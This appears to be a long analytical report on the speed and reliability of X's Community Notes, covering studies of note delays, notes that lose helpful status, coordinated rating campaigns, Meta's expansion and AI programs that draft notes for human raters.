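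The 93.1% is a share of posts, although NewsGuard described it as a share of false claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 claims went unflagged, so the share by claim is 85%. The 27 claims match the number in NewsGuard's election tracker. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) notes that the news agency AFP, whose report carried the 93.1%, did not explain the calculation. The count was also a snapshot, so it doesn't measure delay, and some of the posts may have received notes later.

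| Study | How the researchers chose posts | Posts | With a visible note | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, war | False posts that had a visible note | Almost 400 | All, by design | Over 7 hours |
| ProPublica, war | Posts repeating 200 debunked claims | 2,000 | About 20% | Hours |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, hurricanes | Popular posts with false or harmful claims | 50 | 10% | 46 hours |
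| NewsGuard, midterms | Posts repeating false election claims | About 188 | 6.9% | Not measured |

### Late notes and missing notes

Only the last column concerns speed, though people often cite all these figures as evidence that Community Notes is too slow. A late note wins agreement after much of the audience has gone. A missing note may never have been written, may have received too few ratings, or may have divided raters. The 93.1% also differs from the roughly nine in ten notes that never reach the public, because many of those notes are poor or are attached to posts that don't need one.

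Disagreement between camps can delay a note or keep it hidden for good, as the simplified scoring example from earlier shows. Note A had ten "helpful" ratings, all from one camp, and a score of 0.19. If one person from the opposing camp also rates it "helpful", a shared viewpoint no longer explains the support, and the score rises to about 0.77. The note is delayed until that person rates it. X's live settings are more cautious and would require more than one such rating.

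Suppose five people from each camp rate a note, and one camp finds it helpful while the other does not. The best-fitting score is about 0.30, below the 0.40 needed for display. A hundred more ratings split the same way would not change the score. The note would pass only if at least two of the five who found it unhelpful rated it "helpful" instead, so waiting longer doesn't help unless later raters judge the note differently.

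In June 2026, a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. The claim was false and easy to check. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta reports that contributors proposed fifty notes correcting it. X displayed none of them, because raters could not agree even on verifiable facts.

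Earlier election samples show the same problem. Fortune (2024) reported a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X did not show accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American elections. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about those elections that had drawn the most votes, so these notes did not lack raters. The researchers judged eleven accurate and necessary, and X had published two.

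In other cases nobody wrote a note. This was true of half the hurricane posts without a visible note. ISD also examined 50 popular posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% had a visible note, and fewer than 15% of the rest had a proposed one, so about two-thirds of the sample had no note of any kind. Programs that draft notes could help with posts like these, but they would only have added another note to the 50 already written for the Los Angeles rumour.

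In ISD's year of data, the median delay was 13.2 hours for notes on political posts and 16.8 hours for notes on others. If disagreement mainly made notes late, the political ones should have taken longer. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with contested subjects is whether a note appears at all. *The Laziness of the Crowd* found the same for posts that are hard to check. Political posts may also attract more contributors, which would speed up the notes that do succeed. Either way, the delay of displayed notes is a poor guide to how well the system handles contested claims.

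A rough calculation suggests that missing notes mattered more than late ones during the war. Under the half-life formula used earlier, a note displayed after seven hours prevents about 26% of a post's reposts. If only a fifth of false posts get such a note, as in ProPublica's sample, and all posts are equally popular, notes prevent about 5% of reposts across the whole sample. Displaying the same notes instantly would raise that to 12%, while putting a note on every false post after seven hours would raise it to 26%. The calculation combines two different samples and assumes that notes on disputed posts would work as well as the notes people accepted, which is doubtful, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the conclusion holds.

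### Fact-checkers and replies

A seven-hour or even a 46-hour delay may look better compared with the alternatives. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) measured how quickly professional fact-checkers responded during the 2022 midterms. It used a list of 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the election that academic groups had recorded as they spread on Twitter. The list included stories whether or not anyone had fact-checked them, so the study could also measure what fact-checkers missed.

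Fact-checkers covered 63 of the 135 stories, or 47%. The median first fact-check came four days after the story first appeared on Twitter, and 32% came more than a week after. By the time of the median fact-check, 79% of the posts about a typical story were already out. Coverage depended more on how easy a claim was to disprove than on how far it had spread. Fact-checkers addressed all nine stories about statistically improbable results but only six of 32 about people being prevented from voting.

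Comparing the four-day delay for fact-checks with the delay of about 15 hours for notes exaggerates the advantage of notes, because the two delays are measured from different starting points. Wack and colleagues timed fact-checks from the first post of a story, while a note's delay is measured from the individual post. A note that appears 15 hours after a post may still be correcting a story that is three days old. The share of spread that happens before the correction is a fairer comparison, and it is similar for both. The median noted post has also had about 80% of its reposts by the time its note appears.

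Notes have an advantage in reach, since X shows them on the post itself. Posts linking to a fact-check made up only 1.2% of the Twitter conversation about stories that fact-checkers had covered. Coverage is harder to compare because one fact-check can answer every post that repeats a story, while a note normally covers one post. Samples that begin with debunked claims, like ProPublica's, also overstate fact-checkers' coverage because they leave out claims that nobody debunked.

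Some notes also link to professional fact-checking organisations. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study by one such organisation, Maldita in Spain, which found that these notes appeared 90 minutes earlier on average than other notes. Having a fact-check to cite may save contributors time and persuade raters, but fact-checkers may also have covered the claims that were easier to settle.

Ordinary replies appear much sooner than notes. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts that later received notes. They trained a language model to find replies that dispute a post and give a reason or evidence. The first such reply came a median of six minutes after the post, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note to be written. On 99.4% of the posts, one of these replies came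 before any note was written. By the time contributors typically wrote a note, the median post had about 15 of them.

The 9.7 hours cover only the time until a note was written, so readers waited longer to see one. But the comparison favours replies in other ways. The model identified replies meant as corrections without checking whether they were right. Its labels matched those of human judges on 91% of a small test set, and the posts averaged about 1,200 replies each, so a few early misclassifications could make the first correction seem to arrive sooner than it did. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues counted only corrective replies that linked to a fact-checking site. About half of these came before the first note was written, and they appeared on only 359 of the posts.

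Replies are fast because nobody has to approve them. A reader who opens the replies to a disputed post may find a correct objection beside several wrong ones, and nothing shows which has support from both sides. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms use replies as an early warning and as source material for notes. That could reduce the hours that pass before someone writes a note, but raters would still have to agree on it.

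### The Oversight Board's advice to Meta

When Meta planned to expand its version of Community Notes beyond the United States, it asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) advises against introducing the programme in countries experiencing crises or protracted conflict. It also advises against introducing notes before or during a major election if there are serious risks to the political process and Meta's own tests show that its safeguards are inadequate.

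Speed is one reason for this advice. The Board found that delays make notes a doubtful primary safeguard in a crisis, when a false claim can lead to violence before a correction is published. But it gives more weight to the harm notes could cause. For example, armed groups could manipulate the ratings, or people without safe internet access could be missing from the pool of raters. Two dominant groups that usually disagree might share a hostility towards a third, and the bridging algorithm could approve a note that incites people against it. Faster notes would not remove these dangers, and could make the last one worse.

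Meta told the Oversight Board that it had made no provisions for adapting or suspending notes in a crisis. It sorts the notes awaiting ratings by how recent they are and how many views the post has, and does not mark any content as urgent.

The Board had little direct evidence about Meta's system beyond some summary figures that Meta gave it in confidence, including the average time to reach agreement in the United States. It relied mainly on research about X. On the speed of notes, it cited Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' mean of 65.7 hours, not their much shorter median. It also cited an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots that began in Southport, England. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note. That count included all their posts, so it does not show what share of their false posts went uncorrected.

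Meta said in its reply, *Community Notes PAO*, that it already tracked many of the factors the Board had recommended. In September 2026 the company began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America.

The American midterms that November were the first national vote since Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November. About a quarter concerned American politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed fact-checkers to flag. Many notes offered opinion or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Like Bloomberg's sample, the collection contains only notes that were displayed. Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's, including the ratings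 and status history of every note, but had not done so by the election. Without those records, outside researchers cannot tell how many correct notes stalled on Meta's platforms, or whether they stalled because too few people rated them or because raters disagreed.

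## X's faster scoring, and notes that lose their status

X now scores notes more often so that they appear sooner after raters agree on them. It also waits a while before displaying a note, because many displayed notes later lose their helpful status and disappear from the post.

### Lightning Notes

In October 2024 X announced that it had rebuilt its scoring system and could now publish what it called "Lightning Notes". According to Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’*, a note could appear as little as 14 minutes and 33 seconds after its author wrote it, and 18 minutes and 20 seconds after the post. If both times belong to the same note, someone wrote it within four minutes of the post, and enough people with different viewpoints approved it in the next 15 minutes. These are record times, and Engadget said it was unclear how often notes would appear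 that fast.

Faster scoring shortened the wait between raters agreeing on a note and X's program registering their agreement. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, said in the interview with Baxter and colleagues that X used to score notes every three to five hours and would soon do so within minutes. Under the old schedule, a note that won enough agreement at a random moment waited on average one and a half to two and a half hours for the next run. With the roughly hourly runs that Laprevotte describes for 2026, the average wait is half an hour, so a typical note would appear one to two hours sooner. Under the half-life formula used earlier, showing a note 13.8 hours after its post instead of 15.3 raises the overall reduction in reposts from 9.7% to 11.6%.

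A saving of that size is hard to find in the published medians. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found a median display delay of 18.1 hours for posts up to June 2024, and de la Fuente and colleagues found 15.6 hours for the year from March 2024 to March 2025. The delay fell, but about seven months of the second study's year came before Lightning Notes, and notes had been appearing sooner for years as more contributors joined.

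The time between a note being written and receiving a verdict has barely changed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 6.2 hours for notes that reached "helpful" status between January 2023 and May 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the American think tank R Street, found a median of 6.3 hours for human-written notes in seven months of data from after the change. R Street also counted "not helpful" verdicts, so the comparison is loose, but a large improvement should still be visible.

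The averages don't settle the question either, because they cover different periods. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 26 hours between a note's creation and its helpful status over the four years to January 2025. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' lower average leaves out the pilot, when notes took several days.

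Two studies of health notes suggest that writing became faster while rating did not. In *Better with Experience* (2026), the median time to the first note is 6.1 to 7.1 hours, depending on the format of the post, compared with 10.4 hours in the earlier study by Wu and colleagues. The median time from note to verdict is 6.4 to 7.3 hours, compared with 7.2 in the earlier study. The apparent gain in writing speed may be a selection effect, because the newer study timed only the 6,336 notes that reached a verdict, and notes written early are more likely to succeed.

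X's faster scoring may also have offset slower rating by contributors. Arora and colleagues found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that total ratings grew by only about 3%. De la Fuente and colleagues had already found that the numbers of ratings and active raters stayed roughly flat over the two years to late 2025. If notes now take longer to collect enough ratings, the median delay could stay at six hours even though X computes scores sooner.

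### The hold before display

A note that qualifies quickly does so on its first few ratings, and the people who rate first may not be typical. X uses a statistical model to estimate whether a note that has just met the conditions for helpful status will later lose it. If the model predicts that it will, X keeps the note in Needs More Ratings for a while to collect more ratings.

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for turning measurements into a probability. X trained it on every note that had met the conditions at some point, including those that later failed them. One set of inputs counts the "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" ratings from people on each side of the viewpoint scale and in the middle. Another measures how widely the viewpoints of the note's supporters vary. The model also uses the reasons raters give for their judgements.

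At first X could hold a suspect note for 30 minutes. On 3 March 2025 X raised the maximum to 180 minutes and introduced a minimum hold of 30 minutes for every note, whatever the model predicts. During the hold, X shows the note as a preview to help gather ratings. On 18 March X changed the rule so that a hold of more than 30 minutes ends as soon as the model predicts that the note will keep its status. The model can only delay a note, because X publishes any note that still meets the scoring conditions after the hold.

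With the same revision, the model also began to take into account whether ratings arrived in a burst and how people rated other notes on the same post. For example, if many raters have said that a post needs no note, they may object to the next note on it too.

These rules come from the source files for X's official guide. Laprevotte's estimate that the preview adds about 45 minutes suggests that the half-hour minimum still applied in 2026. Under that minimum, a newly written note can no longer match the record of 14 minutes and 33 seconds. Only a note that X copies from an earlier post with the same image or video can appear that soon.

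When X lengthened the hold, it also raised the limit on false alarms, from 25% to 60% of the notes that would keep their status. If 100 notes meet the conditions and 70 of them would stay up, the model could delay at most 17 of those 70 under the old limit and can delay up to 42 under the new one. X does not report how many of the other 30, which would lose their status, the model delays.

Under the half-life formula, delaying a sound note by half an hour removes about 6% of its effect on total reposts, and delaying it by three hours removes about 30%. If a note would have appeared six hours after its post, a three-hour hold lowers the reduction in total reposts from 30% to 21%. If it would have appeared after 18 hours, the reduction falls only from 7% to 5%. The full three-hour hold can therefore cancel the entire gain from faster scoring.

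The hold is also short compared with the time notes take to lose their status. In the spring 2023 data that Slaughter and colleagues used for *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, notes that lost helpful status did so a median of 15.5 hours after first gaining it. Most of the ratings that make a note lose its status therefore arrive after even a three-hour hold ends, unless the preview attracts them earlier. The model has to predict those later ratings from the ones it already has.

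### Approval on fewer ratings

In November 2025, X began testing a scorer called the Gaussian Model, which can publish notes after fewer ratings. X said it could bring readers many more helpful notes, and at first showed the additional notes only to a random test group. De la Fuente and colleagues link the test to criticism that notes appear too slowly, and wrote in December 2025 that its effects still needed study.

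In a later experiment, X previewed notes that were still early in the rating process but already had strongly positive ratings from people with different perspectives.

Both changes could save more time than scoring notes more often, because they shorten the wait for raters, which accounts for most of the delay. They also give each early rating more influence. If the first ten raters are unrepresentative, the next ten can correct the result only if X waits for their ratings.

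### Three in ten displayed notes disappear

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) measured how often notes lose their helpful status after X displays them. It covers 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost that status. Only 7% of the proposed notes appeared and stayed up.

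Some posts had a second note that remained. Of the 35,265 posts with a displayed note, 25,437 had at least one that lasted, and about 28% had none. Slaughter and colleagues found a similar pattern over a shorter period, with 20.6% of noted posts having a further change of status within 48 hours of the first note's appearance.

Studies of delay can omit these notes. For instance, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' medians exclude any note that X displayed for a day and then permanently returned to Needs More Ratings.

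Many people see a note before it loses helpful status. Slaughter and colleagues found that, on posts whose notes lost that status, 65.9% of the views in the 48 hours after the note first appeared came while it was visible. This means that about two-thirds of those views came with a false correction if the note was wrong, and about a third came without a valid one if it was right.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs wanted to know whether display itself changes how people rate a note. They used an interrupted time series, a design that tracks a measurement before and after an event and looks for a sudden jump. They counted ratings in 15-minute periods, from four hours before a note appeared to four hours after, and fitted this model:

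outcome = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × displayed + β₃ × (displayed × time) + note effect

"Displayed" is 0 before the note appears and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β₂ measures the immediate jump, and β₃ measures any change in the trend. The note effect accounts for some notes attracting more ratings than others throughout.

The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% when a note appeared. The jump was 17.3% for notes that kept their status and 89.5% for notes that later lost it. The paper's second outcome, rating leaning, is the number of "helpful" ratings minus the number of "not helpful" ones in each period. It also rose, and most for the notes that later lost their status.

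To find out who was responsible, the team compared each rater's history with that of the note's author. They classed raters as similar or dissimilar based on how much the two had agreed on other notes, and put everyone in between in a general group. Similar raters gave 26.5% of the ratings in the eight-hour window, dissimilar raters 7.9% and general raters 65.6%.

| Raters | Change in leaning, all displayed notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
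|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| General | +0.139 | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Opposed | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |
| Everyone | +0.255 | +0.154 | +0.503 |

The changes look tiny because each covers only 15 minutes. If they lasted for the full four hours, a note that later disappeared would have a net gain of about nine "helpful" ratings from like-minded and general raters, and a net loss of just over one from opposed raters.

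A note can disappear even as it gains "helpful" ratings, because X's bridging algorithm discounts approval that comes from only one side. Note B, in the earlier scoring example, passed with a score of 0.79 after five people from each camp rated it "helpful". Suppose X displays it, and then 30 more people from one camp rate it "helpful" while 25 from the other rate it "not helpful". The note now has 40 "helpful" ratings out of 65, but its score falls to about 0.38 and X takes it down.

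Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs then reran X's published code without the ratings that like-minded and opposed raters gave after the notes were displayed. The scores of notes that had disappeared rose substantially, while those of stable notes fell slightly. When they removed only the opposed raters, the scores of disappeared notes rose more than those of any other group. They conclude that most notes disappear because of polarised or strategic rating rather than poor quality.

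The rerun supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem to, because removing the people most likely to object would raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one. The paper also reports how much the scores changed, but not how many of the 13,202 notes would have stayed above the threshold. Removing the same number of ratings at random would provide a useful comparison.

The jump at display could also have other explanations. Leaning is a difference between two counts, so it grows when more people rate, even if nobody becomes more partisan. If 60% of opposed raters always dislike a note, doubling their number doubles the negative balance. Another explanation is that X displays notes just after they receive unusually good ratings, which some get by luck. Later ratings would then tend to be less favourable even if X had not displayed them.

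### What a lost status means

A note may lose its status because it was wrong. Early in the rumour that Spencer Pratt's votes had gone missing in Los Angeles, an AI-drafted note repeated the false claim, citing news sites that had briefly displayed incomplete results. The draft was later corrected, and DiResta reports that the erroneous notes never won agreement from raters. If X had required fewer ratings, it might have published one and then had to withdraw it.

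Errors of this kind probably don't explain most reversals. If a typical note disappeared because people discovered a mistake, general raters should have turned against it along with opposed raters. Instead, general raters' ratings became more favourable on balance. But an accurate note that is slanted or unnecessary could produce the same pattern, and it would be reasonable for such a note to lose its status.

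After notes were displayed, opposed raters became more negative about those citing left-leaning or unbiased websites, while the team found no clear change for those citing right-leaning ones. Opposed raters also became more negative about notes with high-quality sources, which makes it less likely that they were mainly removing badly sourced notes. However, a note can misreport a good source, and nobody checked whether the 13,202 notes were true.

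A note can also lose its helpful status because of a change in who has rated it. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's code on data up to December 2025 without the ratings of the most active people. When they removed just ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 notes (3%) lost helpful status. About a fifth of raters give four-fifths of all ratings, and the most active tenth are the most politically polarised. A note could therefore lose its status if a few very active raters judge it late, even when none of its earlier supporters has changed their mind.

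Nudo and colleagues got the 3% figure by erasing everything the ten people had ever rated, which also affects the program's estimates of other raters, and by letting the program rescore notes that X had already locked. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many real reversals happen this way. The experiment shows how much can depend on ten people, but not whether their ratings were good.

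Sometimes people organise to vote a note down. *Get Noted* (CJR, 2025), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes one such case. The account Shadow of Ezra claimed in a post that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recorded telephone call. A note refuting this gained helpful status after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about 24 hours later the note lost that status.

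The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. It is unclear how many subscribers could rate notes, so the timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. But in simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress notes it targeted. X has since announced a check for notes that score much lower among randomly sampled raters. The check applies to notes about to gain helpful status, so it guards more against groups that vote a note up than against groups that vote one down.

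The subject of a post also makes a difference. Converted into odds, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs' estimates imply that a note's odds of disappearing were 18% higher on political posts than on other posts, 17% higher on health posts and 31% lower on science posts. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by verified accounts and by people with many followers. Corrections to these posts would reach the most readers, including the most people with a reason to fight them.

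### Checking whether notes are true

In a 2024 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), Allen, Desai and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines directly against the evidence. Baxter and colleagues cite the study's finding that the notes it reviewed were highly accurate.

The high accuracy of the vaccine notes is hard to reconcile with the idea that most reversals remove errors. Health notes disappear more often than average, so if mistakes were the main cause, they should contain more mistakes than average. But if the reviewers saw only notes that were still visible, they would have missed any that raters had already removed, and those removals could partly explain the high accuracy. Vaccine notes are also easier to verify than most, because a checker can compare them with published research. In the first hours after a shooting or a vote count, there may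 be no reliable account to compare a note with.

The Gaussian Model and early previews threaten the accuracy of displayed notes more than any other measure, since both act on less evidence. More frequent scoring threatens accuracy less, because the standard for approval stays the same. It is more likely to increase reversals, as X will publish some notes while their ratings happen to be favourable, when under the old schedule those ratings might have fallen before the next scoring. Any mistake would also reach more readers, because the note would appear earlier in the post's spread.

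Holds should reduce errors and reversals, but they can keep accurate notes from readers. A note may lose its agreement during the hold and never appear. It would then count as neither a false note nor a reversal, so both measures would improve even if the note was true. Detecting the loss would require checking unpublished notes.

### A test of faster scoring

The reversal study's data end in July 2024, three months before Lightning Notes, so they can't show what faster scoring did. Researchers could next compare the share of notes that lost their status before October 2024, between then and March 2025, and after the longer holds began that month. They would have to adjust for the American election, which came soon after Lightning Notes and probably brought more political notes. They would also have to count notes that failed during the hold. Otherwise the share of reversals would fall in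 March 2025 simply because X had stopped displaying some notes that would later have lost their status.

The old schedule might allow a cleaner test. When X scored notes every three to five hours, a note appeared almost at once if it met the conditions just before a run, but waited for hours and gathered more ratings if it met them just after. The length of the wait was largely a matter of chance. Researchers could replay X's code on the published ratings to find when each note first met the conditions, then compare the notes that appeared at once with those that had to wait, including any that no longer qualified by the next run.

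If the notes that appeared at once lost their status more often than those that waited longer, faster scoring probably increased reversals. Experts could then check the accuracy of a sample from both groups without knowing which notes had lost their status. That would show whether the longer wait had mostly kept false or accurate notes off posts.

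## AI-written notes: faster drafts, the same human raters

X's faster scoring shortens the wait for a note by perhaps an hour or two. More of the wait, nine or ten hours for a typical post, comes before anyone writes a note. In July 2025 X announced that programs could write notes too, which it said had "the potential to accelerate the speed and scale of Community Notes" (The Week, 2025).

Developers connect these AI note writers to X through the AI Note Writer API, which lets a program fetch posts, propose notes, read the ratings its notes receive and delete notes it has proposed, but not rate notes. Contributors see a label on AI-written notes and rate them like any others, and the same bridging algorithm determines which ones appear.

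### How X controls the programs

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. A year later, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) described how the interface works and how X's own program, the Community Writer, uses it. Most of the paper's figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026, when the researchers paused changes to the system to measure it.

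A new program must pass automatic tests on its latest 50 notes before contributors see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must link to working pages, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A third test uses a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began the tests, 32 later published a note and 19 were still active.

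X then limits how many notes each program can submit, according to its record:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes counted

The main version of this measure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writing about posts few people see doesn't count against a program. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Of the human notes that reached a verdict or received at least ten ratings, 10.4% were judged helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. Under X's formula, a program with that record could submit about five notes a day.

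X also lets programs write notes only on posts it supplies in four feeds, ordered by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note.

| Feed | Signal required | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests, with a lower bar | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
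| XL | One request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

A post normally enters the XXL feed first and moves into the smaller ones as requests accumulate. The XXL feed is much faster, and a tenth of its posts are no more than nine minutes old. But most posts in it will never get a helpful note, so a program that writes about too many of them will have a low hit rate. X opens this feed only to programs whose helpful notes have outnumbered their unhelpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days.

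### A post's path through the Community Writer

Suppose someone asks Grok whether the two-year-old explosion video from the first example shows this morning's news. The question can put the post in the XXL feed, where the Community Writer picks it up. A model estimates whether the post will ever get a helpful note, based on its text, engagement and author's history. Only 17% of posts in the XXL feed pass. The program takes the newest posts in each queue first, so a backlog doesn't delay them.

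Two language models then research the post on the web and on X. One is a standard version of Grok, and X trained the other further on Community Notes data. Each can draft up to three notes or decline to write any, and the program keeps each model's best draft.

The drafts go through several filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another checks whether it resembles notes that recently failed. A third compares screenshots of the post with those of the pages the note cites. For example, if a note says that footage of an explosion is old, a cited page has to show the same footage.

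If a draft passes, the Community Writer submits it and checks its ratings every 60 seconds. From the third rating on, another model uses the ratings from people on each side and in the middle of the viewpoint scale to estimate the note's chances of success. The program deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. A note may get a revised version if it is still undecided after one hour, and again if it is still undecided after three.

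Most posts drop out before the program submits a note. In the four weeks of June, 682,889 posts entered the XXL feed and 116,649 passed the prediction model. The language models drafted notes on 76,787 of them, and the program submitted notes on 8,981. Of those 8,981 posts, 946 got a helpful note.

This selection saves raters' time but misses some posts that people would have noted successfully. The XXL feed included 73.4% of the posts that received helpful human notes, and 55.8% remained after the prediction model filtered the feed. The model therefore rejected about a quarter of these posts in the feed before drafting began, although some were considered again when they reached a smaller feed.

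### What it produced in June 2026

The Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes proposed in the period and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Other writers therefore used almost four times as many ratings per helpful note. Part of the saving in ratings comes from deleting notes after only a few ratings, and nobody knows how many of the deleted notes later raters would have approved.

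On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted. Some of the other writers were also programs, and the Community Writer came before them on 95% of posts. The 60% figure counts a lead of one minute the same as a lead of ten hours.

X as a whole displayed 86% more helpful notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, an increase Miller and colleagues attribute partly to AI writers. They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but judging by their figures, other writers' output seems to have shrunk. For every 100 helpful notes a day in September 2025, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, it wrote about 97, and everyone else, including the other AI writers, wrote about 89.

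People may be writing fewer successful notes because programs write them first, or because people were losing interest anyway. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported in early 2026 that Community Notes was gradually declining and that AI notes partly hid the decline. If the decline would have happened without AI, the 86% figure understates how much the programs added.

Of the posts that got a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, and there AI may have made a note appear sooner. On others, perhaps no human would have written a note anyway, in which case the post would have had none without AI.

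All six authors work for SpaceXAI, the company behind Community Notes, so they are assessing their own system. They have published the Community Writer's code, and outsiders can check many of the results against X's public notes and ratings. But the paper's interpretation is most open to doubt where it depends on how people would have behaved without AI writers, which the data can't show.

### A slower program with better ratings

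Outside researchers found that an AI writer could also be slower than people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On the 814 posts with both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note.

The AI notes also received fewer ratings than human notes (a median of 22, compared with 51), and a smaller share reached helpful status (13%, compared with 18%). Lateness could explain both differences. A late note has fewer chances to gather ratings, and the bridging algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, which have less evidence to outweigh its penalty on the score. When Li and Bakker compared notes written at about the same time, they found no sign that the AI ones attracted fewer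 ratings.

They therefore compared individual ratings, adjusting for each rater's viewpoint and habits. On a scale from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", centrist raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, whose support a note also needs.

In a second test, Li and Bakker reran X's scoring using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference is small, and reading one note may have affected how a rater judged the next. Still, both tests suggest that the AI notes were at least as good as the human ones, and that lateness accounts for much of their lower success rate.

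The program was late because X offered it posts only after enough users had flagged them. Its record would have met the June 2026 conditions for the XXL feed, since about 210 of its notes were rated helpful and fewer than 20 were rated not helpful. The gap between this program and the Community Writer therefore probably has more to do with how soon each could access a post than with how fast it could write a note.

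### Independent counts

Other researchers have measured AI's share of notes from X's public data, and their figures fit the rapid growth that Miller and colleagues describe.

| Source | Period | Writers counted | Share of helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| Indicator | December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% |
| Indicator | Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% |
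| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | Community Writer | 52% |

R Street expected AI to produce 10 to 20% of all proposed notes by mid-2026, but the Community Writer alone produced 41% in June. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes were rated helpful, about twice the 8.9% for human notes. The comparison slightly favours AI, because nearly 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X doesn't display those. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.8%.

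In May, Indicator described the operators of the leading bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six dominant ones. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts. In June it submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day, nearly three times X's daily quota, so the quota presumably applies to each account separately.

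One main author can repeat the same mistake across thousands of notes, a risk that many human authors don't carry. Raters should catch most mistakes before the public sees them, but contributors can see a draft as soon as the program submits it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI draft that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of that autumn's Boston protests to 2017. The note never gained helpful status, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

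### The queue moves to the raters

A program can write a note in minutes, but the note still has to wait for people to rate it. X's formal minimum is five ratings, though Miller and colleagues found that notes generally need at least ten to be rated helpful. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten, so even good ones had practically no chance of appearing.

More drafts can make this shortage worse. Suppose contributors give 1,000 ratings a day and each note needs ten to appear. At most 100 notes can then appear each day. If the number of drafts rises from 100 to 200 and the ratings are spread evenly, each note gets five and none appears. Real ratings are concentrated on popular posts, so some notes still appear. But judging by Arora and colleagues' figures for early 2026, total ratings have barely grown while the number of notes has risen sharply.

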